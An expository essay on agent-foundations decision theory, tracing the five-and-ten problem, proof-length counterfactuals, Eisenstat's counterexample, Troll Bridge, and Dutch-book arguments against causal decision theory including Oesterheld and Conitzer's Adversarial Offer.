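In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published MIRI's report on tiling agents, which have no motive to change their own design. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a given goal. At a MIRI workshop that December, Fallenstein examined whether spurious proofs could mislead this agent (*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, 2013).

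Its own proofs can't mislead this agent, because it considers only the act it ends up doing. If it takes a bill after proving "if I take this bill, I achieve the goal", the "if" part is true, so a sound proof system guarantees that it achieves the goal. If the goal is to get at least $7, the agent can't take the $5. Slepnev's agent can be misled because it also has to work out what would have happened if it had done something else.

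An agent with a fixed goal doesn't try to do better than the goal requires, while a realistic agent usually can't find the best possible act, let alone prove that it is best. Fallenstein therefore considered a compromise called a "meliorizer", which does a fallback act unless it proves that another act is better. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent might prove that taking the $10 leads to $1 and taking the $5 leads to $5, and so take the $5. Because it then doesn't take the $10, the first statement is vacuously true. Fallenstein noted that Slepnev's example is easy to adapt to this agent. An agent that doesn't try to find the best act can still be misled if it compares the act it does with one it doesn't do.

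### Whether the formalisation is to blame

Some readers thought Slepnev had created the problem by using the logical "if" where people use a different one. Under the logical "if", every claim that starts "if Gore had won in 2000" is true, simply because he lost, whereas people who hear those words imagine a different vote in Florida. A commenter under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* called the problem "quite specific" to this substitution and didn't expect a formalisation that avoids it to be hard to find. In 2012, a commenter named Dmytry had recommended hiding the agent's source code from it, so that it would treat its output as an unknown variable.

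These critics are right when the agent only has to choose between the two bills. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that the agent could get the correct answer by asking what the world would pay any program that took the $10, instead of asking about its own program. But proof-based agents were supposed to recognise copies and predictions of themselves, which they do by reasoning about their own code. If the agent replaces only its own act with a variable and leaves the predictor's copy unchanged, it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To do better, it must find everything in the world that depends on its decision. Slepnev said that nobody knew how to do this in general. Drescher had found the same difficulty in TDT.

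Dmytry also suggested making the agent slightly unpredictable, as any physical machine is, so that it could never prove what it would do. Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If the same random event affects both copies, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If separate events affect them, the randomness doesn't help the agent work out how the copies' choices are related. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

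*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objected to the use of Löb's theorem. To prove that a proof of P would make it take the $5, an agent must prove that it would find that proof before any proof favouring the $10. It can't do this in general, because it can't prove that its own system is free of contradictions. If its designer instead told it to look for one particular statement, its failure would be unsurprising. Someone replied that the question of how an agent should reason about acts it won't do doesn't depend on any one algorithm, and that people often have to alter an algorithm deliberately to expose the problem.

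The objection correctly identifies a gap in informal versions of the argument. Benson-Tilsen points out two steps that require the agent to know its search order, and observes that if they always worked, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10. But the objection doesn't apply to the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which looks only for proofs that favour the $5, or to Benson-Tilsen's agents, which know their search order and aren't looking for any particular answer. So the failure depends on the agent's design, but it can also occur in agents that weren't built to fail.

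A similar problem arises without proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between the bills using the probabilities from a logical inductor. With some logical inductors, the agent never learns to take the $10. It can't observe the result of an action it doesn't take, so a low estimate for the $10 may never be corrected. Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent try each action some of the time, which lets it learn realistic estimates if it faces similar choices often enough.

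## Eisenstat's counterexample and the Troll Bridge problem

An agent that searches for proofs needs some way to tell which provable "if" statements describe what would really happen. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant suggested that proof length might be enough. Garrabrant conjectured that, for two statements P and Q, if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q", then Q is a "legitimate counterfactual consequence" of P.

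The five-and-ten problem shows why this was plausible. The misleading statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent takes the $5. To prove it, one must first prove that the agent takes the $5, which may require working through the agent's whole program. But "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" follows in a line or two from the program that pays out. A very short proof can't include a refutation of P, so it presumably relies on a real connection between P and Q.

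Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. Nobody had a definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, so he relied on cases where people's intuitions agree. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an empty box is a legitimate consequence of taking both boxes, even for an agent that will take only one. He also didn't specify how much shorter a proof had to be, because he wanted a single pair of statements to be able to refute the conjecture. Most people at the workshop expected to find such a pair quickly. After many failed attempts, they began calling the conjecture the "trolljecture".

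### A payoff that depends on the consistency of arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat, who had been at the workshop, posted a counterexample in a comment on the conjecture. Fallenstein thought one step assumed that everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true, and offered a similar example that would work even if that step failed. Eisenstat supplied the missing argument and agreed that he had skipped too much. He then wrote up a version with a simpler agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

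The agent chooses between two acts, and the payoff for act 1 depends on whether PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes act 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 10", and takes act 2 otherwise. Since mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, it seems clear that the agent would get 10 if it took act 1. Yet PA proves that the agent would get 0.

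The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system such as PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Let X be the statement "the agent takes act 1 and doesn't get 0". Reasoning in PA, suppose X is true.

1. Act 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent. The agent took act 1 and didn't get 0, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 leads to 10. So there is such a proof.
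3. Given that proof, PA can also prove that the agent's search succeeds and that it takes act 1. PA therefore proves that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it can't also prove "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0". That statement is the negation of X, so PA can't refute X.
5. If PA can't refute X, then adding X to PA as an axiom gives a consistent system.

These steps used only PA and the assumption X, so the system PA + X proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that system is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes X, which means it proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0".

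That would be unremarkable if PA could prove that the agent doesn't take act 1, since any "if" statement about act 1 would then be provable. But it can't. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the one the agent is looking for, so PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes act 1 and gets 0. If PA could also prove that the agent doesn't take act 1, or that act 1 doesn't lead to 0, it would prove its own consistency.

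So there is a proof that act 1 leads to 0 and no proof that it doesn't. The conjecture then implies that if the agent took act 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. To answer the objection that a nonexistent proof has no length to compare, Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. PA can then prove that act 1 leads to 10, by a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes act 2. But any proof that act 1 leads to 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise have found it and taken act 1. The length of the proof that act 1 leads to 0 grows only with the logarithm of n.

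Eisenstat blamed step 2, the inference from the act that the search must have succeeded. It is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the act. Someone using Pearl's method for causal graphs would remove the arrow from the search to the act before working out what the act leads to, but nobody had an equivalent operation for logic.

Eisenstat also considered a defence of the conjecture. Perhaps what would happen depends on what the reasoner knows, and a reasoner that uses only PA doesn't know that PA is consistent. But such a reasoner should be unsure whether act 1 leads to 10 or to 0, whereas the conjecture makes it certain of 0.

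### The revised conjecture

In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire tried to save the idea, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. Given a set of axioms, he assigned each statement a score between 0 and 1. The score is close to 1 if the statement has a short proof and its negation has only much longer ones. Even if the axioms contradict one another, which makes every statement provable, the scores can still differ because some statements take longer to prove than others.

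For Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire added to PA the axioms that PA is consistent and that the agent takes act 1. Together with PA, these are contradictory, since the agent takes act 2 if PA is consistent. But a payoff of 10 can be proved from them in only a few lines, by following the program that sets the payoff. The shortest proof he could see of a payoff of 0 used Gödel's theorem. The score for 10 is therefore high, which agrees with intuition. LaVictoire meant the method for an outside observer and made no claim about an agent that used it to choose.

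He hoped that if the revised conjecture was false, its failure would at least be instructive. A note at the top of the post now records that it fails too, because of another counterexample from Eisenstat. Eisenstat said there was nothing deep about the counterexample, since it is easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate. One commenter thought the revised conjecture gave the right answer in the new example and kept it as the best candidate available. A defender could always claim that the answer was right, because there was no agreed definition of a legitimate consequence.

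Eisenstat doubted that any ordering of mathematical facts would do what causal order does in Pearl's graphs. He thought it absurd to ask whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. According to *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, no graph without loops can give the right answers if there are two statements that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but don't correspond to the same imagined world.

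### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's example was later turned into a story, which Demski published in *Troll Bridge* in 2019. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as an unsound logic. The agent could wade through the stream instead, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. Demski credited all the results to Eisenstat and thought, but wasn't sure, that Benson-Tilsen had come up with the troll.

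| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent tries to prove what each act leads to and takes the act with the highest value it can prove. It will cross only if it has proved that crossing leads to +10 or to 0. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses anyway.
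2. Since it crossed, PA must also have proved that crossing leads to +10 or to 0.
3. PA can prove that the agent crosses, since it can check the search that led to crossing. So PA proves that the agent gets two different payoffs, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

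The agent finds the proof of B and proves that not crossing gets it 0, so it doesn't cross. The bridge would have been safe, though, because PA is consistent.

Demski objects that this agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is instead certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't criticise it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

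Demski compares the problem to Smoking Lesion, the better-known form of Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem, in which a lesion makes people prone both to smoke and to develop cancer. Crossing corresponds to smoking, and inconsistency corresponds to the lesion. The agent avoids crossing because it would be a sign of something bad that crossing doesn't cause. Demski attributes this to a way of evaluating acts that the agent shares with agents using evidential decision theory (EDT). Both add the act to what they know, as if they had observed themselves doing it, and then work out what follows.

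Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. If it crosses by default, its crossing no longer shows that it proved anything. Demski replied that one could adjust the troll to count crossing by default as crossing for a dumb reason too. He also thought it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended so heavily on its default.

### Agents that use probabilities

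Demski shows that an EDT agent may refuse to cross, though one might expect an agent that weighs risks to do so. For an agent that assigns probability p to an explosion, crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below one half.

This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and probability 1 to anything its logic proves. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays put if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

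Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent is therefore certain that crossing leads to −10 and refuses to cross.

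The agent refuses to cross however small the loss and however confident it is in its own logic. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk against the reward would cross unless it was almost certain of an explosion, but this one still refuses. The agent does not have to know every logical truth. It only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

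Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. A designer could make the agent cross at random now and then so that it learned the bridge was safe, but the troll in the matching version of the problem punishes random crossing, since that isn't a good reason to cross either. Demski argues that random exploration works much like the chicken rule, because both keep an agent from being sure that it won't take some action. He reports, without proof, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then discover the Löbian proof and stop.

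He distinguishes this failure, which occurs whatever the agent's initial beliefs, from one that can affect an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards without doing any logic. If the troll punishes exploration, a reinforcement-learning agent that starts out pessimistic about the bridge may never learn to cross, but one that starts out optimistic crosses from the beginning and keeps crossing.

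The chicken rule was supposed to protect agents from spurious proofs like those in the five-and-ten problem, but an agent that follows it may refuse to cross a safe bridge. Removing the rule would expose the agent to spurious proofs again. Demski suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might provide another way to reject these proofs, but he also says Troll Bridge may be too hard.

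### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

The first commenter under Demski's post paraphrased the agent's reasoning in plain English and thought it sounded sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski accepted the paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning wasn't obviously defective.

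Demski argued against the agent's reasoning with an example from chess. A player sees that giving up the queen would force checkmate in four moves. But usually only poor players expose their queen, and a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so the player decides against it. Demski thought this was backwards, because a player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether it is foolish. The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day should be wary of moves that especially attract bad players. Demski conceded this, and agreed that the agent's reasoning made sense if Troll Bridge was really analogous. He still rejected a circular version, in which the move looks foolish only because the player expects to blunder afterwards, and the player expects to blunder only because the move looks foolish.

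By the end of the exchange, he conceded that the proof-based agent might be the sane one. He based his argument instead on the probabilistic agent, which he had recently added to the post. That agent can treat crossing as a calculated risk, and its only reason to be certain of disaster is the Löbian proof itself.

Another commenter explained much of the disagreement by distinguishing the onlooker's view from the agent's. An onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because an agent with that program would cross only if something had gone wrong. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed and said he had been trying to point out this problem. A committed evidential theorist could answer that an agent has no better guide to its own acts than the onlooker has, and some defenders of proof-based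 agents say the agent is right to think it controls whether PA is consistent. Demski called this belief the crux, because he thought the example counts against proof-based decision theory almost entirely to the extent that the belief is unreasonable. The agent's unconditional refusal to cross is harder to defend, since an agent of a different design could cross the same bridge and collect the 10.

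Someone else suggested that a person in this situation could think "I'm generally pretty reasonable", cross, and not dwell on it. Demski replied that an agent would first need to know when to stop thinking, which is the unsolved problem in "agent simulates predictor". The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, probably before its beliefs were any good.

### Demski's later view of counterfactuals

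Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory (CDT), in a broad sense that covers any theory in which what would happen if an agent took an action can differ from what the action is evidence for. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski recalls resisting this argument for a long time because he couldn't see what logical causation was supposed to be. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think that question needed an answer.

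On Eisenstat's view, beliefs about what would happen if an agent took some action are subjective, as probabilities are. The rules of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together, so that the chances of rain and of no rain tomorrow add up to one, but they don't determine what those chances should be. Similarly, a theory of beliefs about what would happen should provide the few rules that make them coherent. Demski's minimal version has one rule: if an agent believes that doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must happen. Experience can therefore refute a belief about an act the agent does.

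An agent with this much freedom can cross the bridge. The Löbian argument assumes that once the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10, it won't cross. But if its counterfactual beliefs don't have to follow its proofs, it can still expect +10 and cross for that reason. The argument then fails, and the troll has no grounds for blowing up the bridge.

Demski still thinks this version allows too much. He argues that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss, against any agent whose expectations about what an act would cause differ from its expectations given that it does the act. Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's argument. The argument seems to lead straight back to EDT, which fails on Troll Bridge.

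Demski's solution is to require the two kinds of expectation to agree in real situations but allow them to differ in hypothetical ones. If an agent expects +10 from crossing on both counts, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. The Löbian argument starts from the assumption that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Under that assumption, the agent's expectation given that it crosses would fall to −10, but its belief about what crossing would cause could stay at +10, and it would still cross. The assumption then doesn't lead to an explosion, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The proof therefore never appears, and the two expectations never differ in practice.

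This approach lacks a method for producing such expectations. Demski wants the agent to learn them from experience, under rules that bring them into line with ordinary conditional expectations over time, but he says he has "not yet concretely constructed any way out". One commenter objected that an unshakeable belief in +10 was not a reasonable answer, even if it did no harm in this case. Another tried to show that Demski's agents would fail on Troll Bridge too. Demski found a faulty step, and the commenter admitted the error but remained uneasy about an agent that would act against its own logic if it ever found such a proof. Demski replied that this was the sacrifice he was making, and that any solution would need something like it, since an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross.

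He also considered a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. He rejected it as a test because it would punish anyone who didn't decide as an EDT agent does, and EDT agents don't cross. The original troll avoids this problem only if supporters of the theory being tested would accept its idea of a dumb reason. Proof-based theorists would agree that acting on an inconsistent logic is dumb, which makes Troll Bridge a better test than most of the problems designed to defeat timeless decision theory.

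### Four years without a readable version

Demski's introduction to Troll Bridge appeared four years after Garrabrant posted his conjecture in 2015. Demski explained that the problem had been "floating around for a while" without a good introduction. Eisenstat's post contained the essential example, but its purely mathematical presentation was hard to follow, and people who had heard of the troll and searched for it wouldn't find the post.

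The delay did little harm to the mathematics, because Fallenstein had spotted a gap in the first version and Eisenstat had filled it. Specialists could check whether PA proved the statement, but the story let many more people consider whether an agent was wrong to act on that proof. Armstrong's point about the default, the argument over chess and Demski's retreat to the probabilistic agent all came in response to the 2019 post. GreaterWrong lists fourteen later posts and comments that link to it.

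Demski posted his own answer, his views on counterfactuals, in April 2021. He had considered the problem "mostly settled" for about a year but had been waiting for more formal results. He called the post a "brain-dump" and warned that it would be much harder to read than his usual ones.

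## The betting argument against causal decision theory, on a forum and in a journal

Demski's answer to Troll Bridge depends on his claim that a bookmaker can Dutch-book any agent whose causal and evidential expectations for an act differ. He developed the argument in two LessWrong posts, one in January 2019 and one in 2020. In those years, Caspar Oesterheld and his doctoral supervisor, Vincent Conitzer, prepared a related argument for an academic journal.

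### Death in Damascus

Demski used an old example that Gibbard and Harper had introduced to decision theory. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death works from an appointment book that reliably predicts where each person will be, and the man's appointment was listed for Aleppo.

If the man expects to stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there too, so running to Aleppo looks better. But once he intends to run, he should expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) stops changing its mind only when it is equally inclined to stay and to run. It then thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and since its choice can't affect where Death will be, it expects a 50% chance of survival whichever city it picks. An agent using evidential decision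 theory (EDT) expects to die whichever city it picks, because its choice is evidence of where Death will be.

### A bet bought and sold back

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski added a side bet to the choice. The agent can stay, run, stay and bet, or run and bet. The bet costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the agent survives. Because the agent places the bet as part of its act, it uses its causal expectations to value the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Right after the agent acts, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now knows which city it chose and is sure that Death chose the same one, so it expects never to pay the 3 and accepts.

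| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second bet | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent can foresee that it will accept the second offer, but it still buys the first bet. The bookmaker will make the second offer either way, and without the first bet the agent currently expects a payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Buying the first bet guarantees −0.5 instead. An EDT agent that was sure of dying would refuse the first bet, accept the second, and finish 0.5 ahead.

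Demski concluded that causal expectations should equal evidential ones for any act with some chance of happening. He added that the bookmaker can take less from an agent the less likely the act is. He also wasn't sure how much weight to give a Dutch book. The post was an edited email, and he called it a short note that did not try to define the set of problems it covered.

A contributor called Diffractor had already objected by email, and repeated it under the post. Diffractor's example was the agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray has struck its circuits. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray strike subtracts another 1,000. The causal expectation for going right is about −10, while the evidential one is −1,010. To exploit the difference, the bookmaker needs the agent to go right, so suppose he sells it a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right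 without being struck. The agent can now make −10 − 1 + 12 = 1 by buying the bet and going right on purpose. Going right is then no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the two expectations are the same. Diffractor thought Demski had found a Dutch book for Death in Damascus, but not for every case where the expectations differ.

Demski replied that the bookmaker could keep the bets smaller than the differences in value between the acts, so that they wouldn't change what the agent did. He supposed that a cosmic ray had a probability of one in a million and that the agent explored at random one time in a billion. While writing, he noticed that his first pair of bets cost the agent money only if it went right, so he tried another pair. Before the decision, the agent can pay a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has struck. That bet is worth about two millionths,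 so the agent buys it. During the decision, the bookmaker offers the agent a tenth of a millionth to take the opposite bet. The agent accepts because it means to go left and would owe money only if it went right, so the bet seems to cost nothing. The two bets cancel, leaving the agent with a certain loss of nine tenths of a millionth, and any certain loss is enough for a Dutch book.

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, posted the same month, Demski asked readers for a general theorem and its assumptions. Nobody supplied one, but a commenter suggested a game that needs no mind-reader. A large group of CDT agents each say "Sensible", which earns $1, or "Exceptional", which earns nothing. Anyone who gave the majority answer then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2. The agents all estimate the majority answer by similar methods, so they tend to make the same choice and lose. The commenter conceded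 that after many rounds the agents might split evenly, in which case the house would stop making money.

### The revised argument

Demski reversed the order of the bets in his second version. The agent now buys a bet before it decides and sells the same bet back while deciding. He wrote edt(a) for the utility the agent expects given that it does act a, and cdt(a) for the utility it expects if it intervenes to do a. Suppose that the two differ and that the agent gives a some probability p above zero. The bookmaker offers a bet B with these terms:

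If the agent does a, B pays s × (cdt(a) − U). Otherwise it pays nothing.

Here U is the utility the agent actually gets from the original problem, and s is 1 if cdt(a) is the larger expectation and −1 if edt(a) is. The argument has three steps.

1. Before deciding, the agent treats its own act like any other uncertain event. It expects U to equal edt(a) if it does a, so B is worth p × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| to it. The bookmaker sets the price, 2d, below that value, and the agent buys.
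2. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. If the agent does a, it now expects U to equal cdt(a), so B is worth nothing. If it does anything else, B pays nothing anyway. It does best to sell in both cases.
3. The agent has paid 2d, received d, and no longer holds the bet.

In Death in Damascus, survival is worth 1 and death 0. The causal expected value of staying (cdt) is 0.5, its evidential expected value (edt) is 0, and the probability that the agent stays (p) is 0.5. The bet B therefore pays the agent 0.5 if it stays and dies, and costs it 0.5 if it stays and survives. Before deciding, the agent values B at 0.25 and would pay 0.20 for it. While deciding, it values B at zero and sells it for 0.10.

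The bookmaker uses only the two expectations and the probability of the act, all of which the agent knows, so he doesn't need to know what the agent will do. Demski also considered the defence that, between the two offers, the agent learns which act it is choosing. He answered that considering an act isn't the same as learning that one will do it. Even if the agent did learn this, it should not have bought a bet that it would want to sell no matter what it learned.

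Demski used "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent did them, so the argument also applies to timeless decision theory (TDT). He believed that an EDT agent should see its act as correlated with a prediction only if the predictor knows more about the act than the agent does. If a predictor is fairly accurate but knows no more about the act than the agent does, a TDT agent must either take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or be open to the Dutch book. He called this unfortunate. He claimed only that causal and evidential expectations ought to agree. He did not conclude that EDT was right, partly because it fails on Troll Bridge.

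### Whether the agent can be unsure of its own act

The argument depends heavily on the requirement that p be above zero. A CDT agent that can work out its own choice gives every other act a probability of zero, and nobody can sell it a bet on those acts. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent agrees with EDT about the result of taking both boxes and disagrees only about taking one, which it knows it won't do. Demski accepted this and offered several reasons an agent might remain uncertain about its choice, including random exploration, the chicken rule and a sense of free will, but he admitted that they were speculation about how widely the argument applied.

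Alex Mennen, a commenter, doubted that any of these sources of uncertainty would make the argument work. Suppose an agent must try every act with a small probability, can choose only which act gets the remaining probability, and prefers b. It buys the bet on a because it might be forced to do a. It then chooses "b, and sell the bet". On the rare occasions when exploration makes it do a instead, it hasn't sold the bet, so it still holds the bet in the only cases where the bet is worth anything.

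Alternatively, the agent may be uncertain because it expects to learn something before it acts. Mennen pointed out that the bet must then refer either to the agent's present expectations or to its later ones. If it refers to the present ones, the agent may have changed its mind by the time it acts and have no reason to sell. If it refers to the later ones, the bet pays only when the agent does something that looks like a mistake at the time. The agent knows it won't do that, so it never buys the bet.

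Demski granted that the exploring agent is not certain to lose money. But he replied that CDT *recommends* the losing trades, and that philosophers judge a theory by the advice it gives to any agent, including one that doesn't always follow it. Causal theorists argue the same way when they use the smoking problem against EDT, since a consistent EDT agent might never be in the position the story describes. Demski added that a deterministic agent with limited computing power may be unable to predict its own choice, and said he would have to think more before replying in full.

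Mennen's objection seems to refute the claim that forced explorers can be exploited, which leaves Demski with a weaker complaint about CDT's advice. The case of the agent that can't compute its own choice is more promising, but Demski would need a theory of such agents to turn it into a proof. He conjectured that the two kinds of expectation should converge over time for these agents.

Demski also assumed that the bets leave behaviour unchanged, even though the agent can now take each act with or without the sale. One commenter objected that buying the bet changes the agent's incentives and therefore its probabilities. Demski answered that the bookmaker could multiply every payment by 0.001, and that ordinary Dutch book arguments also assume that bets don't affect the events they concern. He conceded that this was not completely convincing, because different rules might apply to events an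 agent controls.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoided both difficulties by building the exploitation into a single scenario. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only when the seller has made a mistake, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. A CDT agent uses the probabilities it had before taking its own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

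P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The sum is at least 1, so one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain money. The CDT agent expects a profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

This is only a loss on average, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore wanted a guaranteed loss. They added a choice before the sale rather than letting the buyer return the box for a fee afterwards, because a buyer who foresaw the fee might not buy in the first place. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to see the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, who at that point treats his Tuesday choice as a fact to be predicted, expects to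 lose $0.25 and pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

A critic might object that this is not a Dutch book, because the seller wins by having inside information. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer. They also compare the case with familiar ones in which a theory's advice changes over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box before the predictor looks, but not afterwards, because it can no longer affect what is in the boxes. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's view changes because it treats a present choice differently from a future one.

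### Coins, policies and ranges of probability

A buyer could beat the seller by tossing a coin she couldn't predict. He would find $3 at least half the time and make $0.50 or more on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, because it estimates that a random choice is worth no more than the better of the two boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to someone who has its source code. The seller could also profit with less than 75% accuracy. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the box she expected the buyer to leave. A CDT buyer would still expect a profit of at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

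Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a more everyday version in a comment on Oesterheld's announcement of the paper. Someone offers to play rock-paper-scissors with him, paying him $6 if he wins and taking $5 if he loses. He knows from experience that he wins 30% of their games and loses 40%, so he should expect to lose $0.20. But whatever the opponent is about to throw, one of his three options wins, one loses and one draws, so the options are worth a third of a dollar on average. A CDT agent will therefore find at least one that seems worth playing. Oesterheld agreed that the two cases were basically equivalent.

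The seller can also leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. Another commenter thought this unfair, because a predictor should be allowed to foresee what an agent does, or sample its choices as often as she likes, but not to punish it for how it chooses. The commenter asked whether the argument still worked under that restriction, and Oesterheld said he didn't think so. If the payoff depends only on the agent's final act and a finite number of samples, a CDT agent always has a "ratifiable" way of randomising, meaning one the agent is still content with when it knows that it will use that method. The article does not state this limit. Oesterheld still considered it fair to predict randomising, because an agent's probabilities, unlike the name of its decision theory, are part of its behaviour.

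The article examines two further repairs. In one, the agent follows the policy it would have committed to at the start. The buyer then refuses to pay on Monday, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. But he still buys a box in the original problem, which has only one decision. Whether he takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem would also depend on whether he had faced some trivial choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor examined him.

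The other repair gives the buyer a range of probabilities. On some of them box 1 is probably empty, and on others box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the least favourable of these, he buys neither box, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their scenario "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and the word "orthodox" is needed because they have shown that something in the standard theory must change, but not that a causal theorist must give up two-boxing.

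### Replies since 2021

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *Poor one-boxers*, rejects this description of CDT. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he argues that an agent should not act on the beliefs it had before it began to deliberate. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that it is empty and leans back, so he ends up undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will be resolved, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that there is no rational advice to give here.

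That defence works well for people, who are seldom completely predictable. It helps less with a program whose source code the seller has read, because Schwarz's theory may have no answer in that case. Oesterheld and Conitzer had said they wanted a theory that works for predictable agents, such as artificial ones.

Schwarz finds a case of Dmitri Gallow's more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a cycle, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the third. An agent that keeps its box expects the next one to hold $100, so it expects that switching would have gained it $40. An agent that switches expects that its first box held the $100 debt, so avoiding it for $60 is also a gain of $40. CDT therefore advises switching either way, yet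 agents that switch lose $60 and agents that don't lose nothing. Schwarz replies that the predictor has put $0 in an EDT agent's first box and a debt in a CDT agent's, so the set-up favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does. People who reject this defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem will also reject it here.

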